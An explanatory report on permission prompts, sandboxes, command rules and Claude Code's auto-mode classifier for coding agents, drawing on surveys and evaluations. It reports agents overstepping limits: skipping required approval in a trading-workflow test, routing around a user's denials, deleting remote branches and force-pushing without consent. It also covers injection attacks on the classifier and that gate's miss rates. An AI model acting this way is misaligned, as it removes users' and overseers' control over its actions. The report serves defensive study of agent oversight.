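Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its commands as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

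The 61% counts anyone who often approves at least one of seven types of action without a close look, so the figures for single types are lower. Among all respondents, they ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, some of those approvals will have been sensible, because a familiar action may need little scrutiny. Familiarity is a weaker reason to skip scrutiny when the action involves secrets.

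Approving an action differs from reviewing code, where the reviewer has a finished text with the changed lines marked and can return to it later. A person at a permission prompt has to predict the effect of something that has not happened yet, usually in the middle of other work. However, survey participants who inspect the changed lines when they review code did approve dangerous or sensitive actions more carefully. The survey cannot show whether that habit causes the extra care.

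Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't establish that awareness makes people careless. But the result gives a team little reason to expect that a talk about the Replit deletion will improve its approvals.

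Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly how people handle each request. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose several answers: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are. Even so, one in five said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The share who said they read carefully is also far higher than the share of testers who stopped the planted command. The comparison is loose because the two groups are different people, but a person can read every word of a command and still miss what it does.

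In the same survey, however, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention if the wording of a request reveals the danger, but it fails when a harmful request looks like the routine ones before it.

### What a person needs at a gate

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what a prompt should contain. In the study, 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests involving email, shared documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set at the start.

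In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, which is visible only in the earlier steps. The table converts the results into catch rates and false-positive rates.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Median time per decision |
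|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

A command's arguments are its details, such as which file goes to which recipient. Adding the arguments, then the restriction and the log, raised the catch rate by 22.5 points in total. The arguments also matter because an approval should cover only the action the person saw. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the reviewed arguments, so a request that changes afterwards needs a new decision.

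A statement of the effect raised the catch rate by another eight points and saved about five seconds per decision. The gain in the catch rate is uncertain, because the statistical interval runs from a 20-point improvement to a four-point decline, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis. The statement also has to be accurate, and they generate it from a record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's own account. In a separate test, the program that searches this record detected 89.2% of the violations, and a person who relies on the statement will probably miss most of the others.

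All four prompts did better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, even the one with only a short description. But half the requests in this study were bad, which keeps people alert, and the tasks did not involve code. The table is therefore better evidence of how the prompts compare than of the catch rate a team should expect.

Better prompts take longer to read, so a person can only handle a few of them. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous. At 33 seconds each, a person would need about 92 hours to review all 10,000, and at a false-positive rate of 14.2% would refuse some 1,400 harmless ones. Reviewing only the 48 actions that the model gate stopped would take less than half an hour. At the rates in the table, the person would refuse about 6 of the 8 dangerous actions among them and release about 34 of the 40 harmless ones.

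The other 2 dangerous actions would go ahead, even though the model had stopped them. Letting a person overrule a gate reduces its false alarms, but also the share of dangerous actions it stops. That may be a good trade for reversible edits, but it is a poor one for deleting a customer's data.

Cutting the number of prompts does not help by itself. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet more overreach got through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group. The rules sorted actions by kind, such as spending or deleting, and participants still had to notice which ones went beyond the task.

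Whether an action can be undone is a better guide to which requests a person should review. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, 40% involved a permanent loss. They built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so one review at the end can replace many prompts. It still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

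How much time an approver has for review depends on the employer as much as on the prompt. In interviews with Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner said that, with three hours to deliver something, they had tested and shipped the agent's work without reading any of it. Another said he often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they do not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Managers who expect approvers to catch mistakes have to count reviewing as work and accept that it will sometimes delay a release.

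An approver also needs the authority to refuse, and the refusal has to take effect. An engineer who will be blamed for a late deployment has permission to refuse but little reason to do so. The software can also weaken a refusal. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that after he denied several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route stayed within the limits he had tried to set. Users often want the agent to find another route, for example when it can finish the task without a sensitive file. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that a prompt let people choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

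## Rule-based gates on commands: sandboxes, allow rules and deny rules

A refusal at a permission prompt covers only one request, and the agent may then try another way to get the same result. A written rule can cover the other ways too, as long as software outside the agent applies it to everything the agent runs. Codex's rules include the sandbox, the approval policy, command patterns that make exceptions, and settings that administrators can lock so that users cannot loosen them.

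### Three actions in Codex's sandbox

The sandbox has three modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the usual choice for local work, it can also edit files and run commands inside the workspace. The workspace includes the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and users can add other folders, known as writable roots. Both modes block network access by default. Full-access mode removes the sandbox.

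When a task needs more than the sandbox allows, Codex asks the user for approval if the approval policy is *on-request*. If the policy is *never*, Codex has to work within the sandbox's limits.

Suppose Codex is fixing a fault in an invoicing program. It edits a file in the project, downloads a package that the fix needs, and copies a sample invoice to a team folder outside the project. The outcome depends on the combination of settings:

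| Action | Read-only, on-request | Workspace-write, on-request (usual preset) | Workspace-write, never | Full access, never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Asks | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Download a package | Asks | Asks | Fails | Runs |
| Write outside the project | Asks | Asks | Fails | Runs |

In the usual preset, the edit runs because it stays inside the workspace. The exceptions are the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders, which Codex can read but cannot write to from the sandbox. The `.git` folder holds the version history, which the user may need to undo a bad edit, and `.codex` can hold the project's rules for Codex. For a folder without version control, OpenAI recommends read-only mode, presumably because edits there are harder to reverse.

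The download stops because the network is off. The user can approve it, or turn the network on and list the domains that commands may reach. If this domain filter is on but no domains are listed, commands cannot reach any outside address. A deny entry always overrides an allow entry. The domain rules check only where traffic goes, so a harmful package on a permitted site would pass. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that test runners and package managers inherit the sandbox's boundaries, so the sandbox would still limit what the package could do during the project's tests.

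In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can use the network to install the packages a user has specified. Codex removes any configured secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

The copy needs approval because the team folder is outside the workspace. If the user has made that folder a writable root, Codex copies the file without asking.

A gate can still block actions when prompts are turned off. With workspace-write and *never*, nobody receives a prompt, but the download and the copy both fail. That combination suits unattended work. Full access leaves no gate on any of the three actions.

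Under *on-request*, the user relies on Codex to ask for permission to leave the sandbox, much as Lemkin relied on the Replit agent to show its changes first. But if Codex doesn't ask, a command that needs the network fails.

This works because the operating system enforces the limits. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's AI Red Team, explains the advantage. A check inside the agent's software can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't see what the programs started by that command go on to do. The operating system's limits apply to every process in the sandbox. NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory:

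- no network access except to known destinations;
- no writing to files outside the workspace;
- no writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

For configuration files, NVIDIA rules out even an approved change by the agent. The user has to make the change by hand.

### Matching the text of a command

Without exceptions, every action outside the sandbox would need a prompt. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which this would apply to 720 of 10,000 actions. Command rules can reduce the number of prompts.

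OpenAI's *Rules* describes the format, which is still experimental. A rule specifies the words a command must start with (the pattern) and whether to allow the command, prompt the user or forbid it (the decision). If several rules match, the strictest decision applies. For example, a rule that allows `gh pr view` lets Codex display any pull request on GitHub that the user can see.

One line can contain several commands, as in OpenAI's example `git add . && rm -rf /`, which prepares files for a commit and then tries to delete everything on the machine. Codex splits a simple line like this and checks each part, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't let the deletion through. It does not try to split scripts with features such as variables or loops, and a rule that allows one command in such a script does not allow the whole script.

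An allow rule removes the prompt and also makes Codex run the matching command outside the sandbox. How much that permits depends on the program. A rule for `black`, which formats Python code, is narrow because a mistaken run would mostly produce unwanted changes in layout. A rule for `python` permits any program the agent writes, with the user's own access to files and the network, because `python` is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Each pattern is a single word, so a reader has to know both programs to see this difference.

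Even a precise pattern tests only the text of the command. The text usually shows which program will run and with which options, but it may not show what a script contains, which system the command will act on, or whether the user asked for it. If the target comes from a settings file, the command to delete a test environment can be identical to the command to delete a live one, so a text rule has to block both or allow both. Pattern lists are also incomplete, because nobody can list every command that could cause a given kind of harm. NVIDIA treats these lists as a backup in case someone misconfigures the sandbox.

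Rules can use facts that aren't in the command if the gate looks them up. Codex supports hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the agent's loop, including before each shell command. A company could write a hook that checks the release calendar before any deployment. The rule would depend on somebody keeping the calendar up to date.

### Settings that users cannot loosen

A rule that users can edit helps protect against the agent's mistakes, but an impatient user can loosen it. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* therefore separates requirements, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. Codex restores the defaults at the next start. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. An administrator who wants to rule out full access has to do so in the requirements, because users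 can change a default.

Administrators' rules can require a prompt for a command or forbid it, but they can't allow it, so they can only make a user's rules stricter. Administrators can therefore use them to tighten rules that are too broad. If a user allows `python` and the administrator requires a prompt for it, the prompt applies. The drawback is that harmless scripts trigger prompts again too.

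OpenAI (2026) reports that its own staff can run Codex only in the read-only and workspace-write modes. The network policy lets Codex reach expected domains, blocks unwanted ones such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published command rules are narrow and let Codex view and list pull requests, and inspect Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers, without changing it. Even these rules need care, because a read-only command can still display confidential data.

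Under these settings, the edit to the invoicing program would still run without a prompt. A download from an unfamiliar domain would need approval, which at OpenAI usually means review by a second model. Whether the copy needs approval depends on where the team folder is. OpenAI automatically adds known development directories, such as `~/development`, to the sandbox, so the copy would run without a prompt if the team folder were inside one of them. Engineers who work across several projects then see fewer prompts, but an agent working on one project can alter the others.

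OpenAI's account shows what one company found workable for its own engineers. It doesn't report how many harmful actions the rules stopped or missed, so it can't show how well they work.

A requirement also has to reach the user's machine. OpenAI's documentation calls delivery of cloud-managed requirements "best-effort". If Codex has no valid saved copy and cannot download one, it fails open and continues without the cloud-managed requirements. Other versions may behave differently, so administrators should test what happens when the download fails. They can also install a requirements file on each machine, which needs no download.

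Permission profiles, a newer format still in beta, combine rules for files and network destinations. They handle omissions more strictly. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, once an administrator lists the permitted profiles, Codex denies all others, including any that later versions introduce.

### How rules loosen in use

Narrow rules tend to get broader. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which it considers equivalent in practice to allowing any command.

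Anthropic does not say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of active users had a rule that permits almost anything, which is about 97% of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of rule writers, about 24% of active users had such a rule. Either way, these rules had stopped working as a gate for roughly a quarter of active users or more. Anthropic also says the share is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but it is unclear which share it means.

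These figures don't include people who skip prompts without writing a rule. Anthropic also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. These are Anthropic's own figures, but OpenAI describes the same habit among its staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

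Trębacz and colleagues blame the friction of approval, since many actions that need it are mundane network calls or simple scripts. The software also makes it easy to loosen the rules. When Codex asks to leave the sandbox, it may propose a rule that would avoid the same prompt in future, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. If the user adds a command to the allow list from the command-line interface, Codex saves the rule in the user's personal settings and applies it to later sessions. This saves time immediately, and the user sees the drawback only if something goes wrong, because the rule produces no further prompts to remind them it exists.

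NVIDIA recommends asking for approval every time an action would break the isolation rules, and considers a single approval for repeated runs inadequate. OpenAI lets its staff approve a type of action for a whole session. NVIDIA's policy prevents one hasty approval from covering later actions, but it produces more prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated.

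A team can avoid part of this dilemma by finding out why a prompt keeps appearing. If a Python script needs to write to one extra folder, the team can make that folder a writable root and keep the script inside the sandbox. An allow rule for `python` would also stop the prompt, but it would remove every limit on every Python script. Similarly, if a program needs to reach one outside service, a domain rule is narrower than an allow rule for the program.

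Anthropic's auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Enforcement and the version approved

An agent may move ahead before approval just to save time. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested this with QuantHarness, a system in which an agent develops trading strategies in stages. Software outside the model controls which tools the agent can use at each stage and when it can move on. The researchers added an artificial delay that the agent could avoid by asking for its dataset to be built before approval. The agent did this in 22 of 30 cases.

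They then ran each of the 22 requests through two versions of the system. The version with the check blocked all of them, and in the version without it, all 22 created files. The difference in outcome therefore comes from the check.

The rate of 22 in 30 is not an estimate of how often agents skip approval in ordinary work, because the test gave the agent an incentive and used one model on one kind of financial code. But the agent skipped approval without an attacker involved, so a team should not assume that an agent will wait just because the workflow requires it.

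Restrictions don't necessarily make an agent less productive. In ordinary runs of the same 30 tasks, the agent completed all 30 workflows correctly with the tool restrictions on, compared with 23 when Mao and colleagues loosened them. The looser version also gave the agent less guidance, so the restrictions may not account for the whole difference.

An approval also has to apply to one exact version. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced a strategy after a reviewing stage had approved it but before the system made it final. They did this in 14 of the 30 cases, chosen in advance, and kept the other 16 as controls. A check that compared the approved version with the one about to become final caught all 14 replacements. Without the check, all 14 became final.

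A deployment script can have the same gap. Suppose a person approves the script, but the agent edits it before it runs. If the approval refers only to the file's name, it now covers text that nobody has reviewed. The gate can prevent this by recording a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's exact contents) at approval and calculating it again just before the run. If the two hashes differ, the gate requires a new approval. The record should also include the command's arguments and the target system, because an unchanged script can still do damage if it runs with the wrong arguments or on the wrong system.

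An allow rule approves future runs in advance, so it has no such protection. It is therefore safer for an installed tool that the agent can't modify than for a script inside the project, which the agent can edit at any time.

### Testing whether a permission is needed

People often grant broad access because they do not know how much a task requires. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out by experiment. Its tool, also called Aletheia, examines the written instructions in a code repository, where an attacker might plant a request for access that the task does not need.

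A language model translates the instructions into separate permissions, such as reading one file or connecting to one server. Aletheia then runs the task once with all the permissions and once for each permission with only that one removed, so *n* permissions take *n* + 1 runs. Every run uses the same task, instructions and starting copy of the project.

Let *C* be the full set of permissions, *C*₋ₚ the set without permission *p*, and *A*(*C*) everything the agent can do under *C*. Aletheia judges *p* unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

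- the result under *C* passes the task's tests;
- the result under *C*₋ₚ passes the same tests;
- *A*(*C*₋ₚ) is strictly smaller than *A*(*C*).

The last condition excludes removals that have no effect. If the agent has permission to read a whole folder, it can still read a file in that folder after losing a separate permission for the file, so a successful run doesn't show whether the agent needed the file.

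In one example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the instructions also include uploading an archive to another machine. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to that machine. If the agent can rename the function without the connection, Aletheia reports the connection as unnecessary and flags the instructions as suspicious.

Aletheia flagged all 314 sets of instructions that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Testing each harmless set took about 44 seconds and cost about $0.22. But Shi and colleagues used one model and gave it the same small task every time, renaming a function. That task needs almost nothing beyond basic access, so the attacks were easy to expose. The few false alarms suggest that the harmless instructions also needed little more than that. Instructions for deploying software would be a harder test.

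Shi and colleagues did not test the allow rules that users write for themselves, but a team could adapt the method by running several typical tasks with each rule removed in turn. A failure would not prove that the rule was needed, because agents also fail for other reasons. A task may also succeed with either of two rules removed but fail with both removed, as when the rules allow two editing tools and either can do the job. The team should therefore repeat the tests after deleting each rule.

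### Requirements for a rule-based gate

A dependable rule-based gate has to meet seven requirements. A team can check each of them without waiting for an accident.

| Requirement | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Enforcement outside the agent | In a test project, tell the agent to take a forbidden action and confirm that it fails |
| No unchecked path | List every tool that can change a system and identify the gate in front of it |
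| An explicit condition | Write examples that should and should not match, and run the rule on them |
| Current data | Disconnect the data source and confirm that the gate blocks or asks |
| A named owner | Ask who can change the rule and who answers for its mistakes |
| A log | Choose a past action and find out which rule or person allowed it |
| Regular pruning | Find the rules that no recent task has needed |

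Tools connected through MCP deserve the most attention among the unchecked paths, because Codex's sandbox does not cover them. An administrator can list the permitted MCP servers, and Codex then enables a server only if both its name and its identity match an entry. This list controls which services the agent can use, but not what it does with them.

A Codex rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match, and Codex tests the rule against them when loading it. The examples also help whoever maintains the rule next, who may not know why a colleague chose a particular pattern.

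The rule's owner also needs authority over the data it relies on, because a rule for top-tier services won't apply to a top-tier service listed in the wrong tier. The owner of a company-wide rule should not be one of the developers it interrupts, because they have the most to gain from loosening it. Those developers still need a quick way to report a rule that blocks legitimate work, or they will look for a way around it.

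A useful log connects each action to the request and the decision behind it. At OpenAI, ordinary security software might record that a process started or a file changed, while the Codex logs record the user's request, the approval decision and the result. Mao and colleagues tested how much organisation matters by asking a language model to find particular pieces of evidence in 44 records of past runs. The model found all the evidence when the files were arranged by stage and linked to one another, 43.2% when it had the same files without that arrangement, and 27.6% when it had only the final files.

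Pruning should cover settings as well as command rules. OpenAI advises administrators to periodically compare users' local settings with company policy. If any loaded configuration file still contains a setting from Codex's older sandbox format, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the newer permission profile. A developer could therefore write a profile that denies access to password files and not realize that Codex is ignoring it.

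## A risk-based gate: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is designed to check whether the user asked for an action, which a command rule cannot do. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, compares a proposed action with the user's messages and blocks the action if it is dangerous and the messages do not authorise it.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code applies written rules first and sends the classifier only what they leave undecided:

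1. *Safe tools and the user's rules.* Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without review. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule sends it to the user, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets it run.
2. *Edits inside the project.* These also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. *Everything else.* Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project go to the classifier.

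Some project files are too sensitive for the exemption for edits. Anthropic's current documentation lists protected paths, including the `.git` folder and Claude Code's own settings. Writes to these paths generally go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches.

Auto mode suspends users' broad allow rules for shell commands and interpreters, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands that could do the most damage. It also suspends rules for package managers' run commands and for starting subagents, which are additional agents that do part of the work. Anthropic concedes that any list of rules to suspend will be incomplete. Even a narrow rule can let through a harmful argument that the rule's author did not foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every allow rule for shell commands. Users who turn it on wait for the classifier more often.

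### A quick filter, then reasoning

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a quick filter, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. Actions that pass the filter run. If an action is flagged, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer is final. Most actions pass the filter, so only a small share need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

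Let *m*₁ be the share of dangerous actions that the filter misses, and *f*₁ the share of harmless actions that it flags. Among the flagged actions, let *m*₂ be the share of dangerous ones that the reasoning stage releases, and *f*₂ the share of harmless ones that it still blocks. For the whole gate:

- false-negative rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂
- false-positive rate = *f*₁*f*₂

The reasoning stage never reviews an action that the filter allowed. It can therefore reduce false alarms, but it cannot correct the filter's misses and may add misses of its own.

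When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason and tells it to find a safer approach and not to try to bypass the block. The session continues, so the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. If the classifier's answer is unreadable or never arrives, Claude Code blocks the action.

After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 false blocks, so a very long session could reach the limit of 20 through false blocks alone. In March 2026, unattended runs ended when they reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run, so an unattended agent gets more attempts.

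### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose because an agent that is about to delete something may write that the user implicitly approved it, and this claim might lead the classifier to allow the deletion. Claude Code also removes tool output to keep injected instructions away from the classifier. The agent still needs that output, so a separate probe scans it first and adds a warning if it looks like an attack.

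Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of input. It did worse on a set of overeager actions when the input included the agent's prose and the tool output, perhaps because the longer transcript gave the agent's framing more influence. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Because tool output is removed, the classifier cannot check facts that appear only there. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted instructions. Scripts that were already in the project pose a similar problem, because the classifier may have only the command that runs them. It can evaluate a script the agent wrote during the session,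 since the script's text is in the tool calls.

Delegation can also obscure who authorised what. The main agent's task for a subagent appears where a user's message normally would, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end, but a problem found then produces only a warning.

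### "Clean up old branches"

An incident in Anthropic's log, in which Claude Code deleted remote branches, shows how the criteria work together. The user had asked it to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. A shell command like this goes to the classifier unless one of the user's rules decides it first. If the quick filter flags the command, the reasoning stage must determine three things.

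*Whether a block rule applies.* The March version had more than twenty block rules in four groups, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on something the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass review and affect other people. Deleting remote branches is destructive, and colleagues may still need the branches.

The gate's decision depends partly on whether an exception applies. The default exceptions are narrow. They include installing packages the project already declares and pushing to the session's working branch, but not deleting other branches.

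The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. The user mentioned branches but may have meant only the local copies. Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised, and here it chose both the server and the pattern, so the classifier should block the deletion.

The agent can then show the user the list and ask which remote branches to delete. If the user names them, the classifier should let the command through. A vague reply may not be enough. According to Anthropic's documentation, an approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers only one action.

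### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the rates before and after the reasoning stage.

| Test set | What the rate measures | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

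By the formulas above, reasoning released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones. In the earlier example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, the filter alone would stop about 9 dangerous actions and 850 harmless ones. With reasoning added, the gate would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Missing one more dangerous action to avoid roughly 800 false alarms makes sense if most of the possible damage is recoverable.

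The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about 9 misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier's miss rate on those could be higher or lower.

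In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. When a user said "Clean up the PR", for example, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, although the user had not mentioned one. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

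Adding dangerous commands to the block rules can help when the classifier fails to detect the danger, but not when it detects the danger and misjudges whether the user consented. In that case, an ask rule helps because it sends matching commands to the user before the classifier assesses consent.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

The test by Ji and colleagues, in which the gate missed 81% of dangerous actions, focused on requests whose scope is easy to misjudge. They wrote 128 requests for four maintenance tasks: deleting branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each task they combined four levels of vagueness, four widths of target and two levels of risk. The vaguest requests were worded like "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The targets of each request sat next to similar items that it did not cover,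 such as another person's job.

Claude Code worked on the requests in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. A fixed policy determined which targets each request authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and another model labelled each one safe or unsafe under the policy. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
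|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| All tasks | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Over all four tasks, the gate stopped safe actions about as often as unsafe ones, so a block was almost no evidence that an action was unsafe. The gate distinguished the two well only on the job-cancelling task. The branch results also cast doubt on how reliably the classifier would block a deletion like the one in Anthropic's example, though 22 unsafe actions are a small sample.

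Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits inside the project, which are exempt from review and never reached the classifier. The test projects contained the records of the jobs and stored files, so editing a record counted as changing the job or file itself. That is less likely in an ordinary software project, where those records usually sit on another system. When Ji and colleagues counted only the actions that the classifier reviewed, it still missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%).

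More explicit requests did not clearly help the gate catch unsafe actions. It missed 81% of them under the most explicit wording and 88% under the vaguest, but the lowest miss rate, 73%, came with wording in between. In high-risk settings, such as a production queue, the gate stopped 25% of unsafe actions, compared with 12% in low-risk settings. It also blocked many more legitimate actions in high-risk settings, where its false-positive rate was 35%, compared with 9% in low-risk ones.

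The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate. The difference is about four tasks out of 128, which could easily be due to chance.

Ji and colleagues ran the test by April 2026, so it covers an early version of the gate. Anthropic's August announcement neither mentions the test nor reports results on deliberately vague requests. It is therefore unknown whether the later changes would improve the figures.

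### Changes and further tests by August 2026

The August announcement described *hard denies*, which address misread consent for the most serious actions. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, an exception or an explicit request for the exact action overrides an ordinary block rule, called a *soft deny*. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. A hard deny applies whatever the user has said. By default, it covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

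A hard deny applies even if the user consents to the action, but it is still a sentence that a model interprets, so the classifier has to recognise that the action is a leak. For actions that must never run, Anthropic directs administrators to deny rules in the managed settings, which block a matching command before it reaches the classifier. Soft denies are weak as company policy because a developer's personal exception can override one that the company has set.

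Anthropic also gave the classifier more context about the repository. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks the state of the files itself and passes the result to the classifier. The gate also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. The classifier still does not see tool output, but these checks give it some of the facts it would otherwise lack.

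Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the effect of the added context. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

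The result on the separate set is the better evidence, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had already seen. Neither result can be compared with the 17% from March, which came from real mistakes by an agent that was trying to help. The August announcement gives no new miss rate for those 52 actions. It also gives no false-positive rate for the strengthened classifier, so readers can't tell whether the classifier also blocks more harmless work.

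Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions, in an evaluation that included Codex. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. Without the gate, the attacks' average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds.

Another reason customer reports are hard to interpret is that blocks can be false alarms. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. To know whether the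 classifier is useful, Gusto would have to check how many of the blocks were correct.

The criteria have also changed. In March, the block rules covered pushing directly to the main branch. By September, the classifier allowed pushes to any branch of the working repository, including the default one, except branches whose names suggest a deployment, such as `production`. Because the criteria change, a published error rate applies only to the version tested. A team that wants a review before code reaches the main branch should enforce it on the server.

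### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. This comparison has the advantage of covering real work. Anthropic's grading model scored harm from 0 to 10 and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages are for harm scored 7 or higher, and auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

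Users chose their own mode, so the comparison is not randomised. They may have chosen manual mode for riskier work, which would raise the manual figure, but they may also have chosen auto mode for longer jobs with more opportunities for an accident, which would bias the result the other way.

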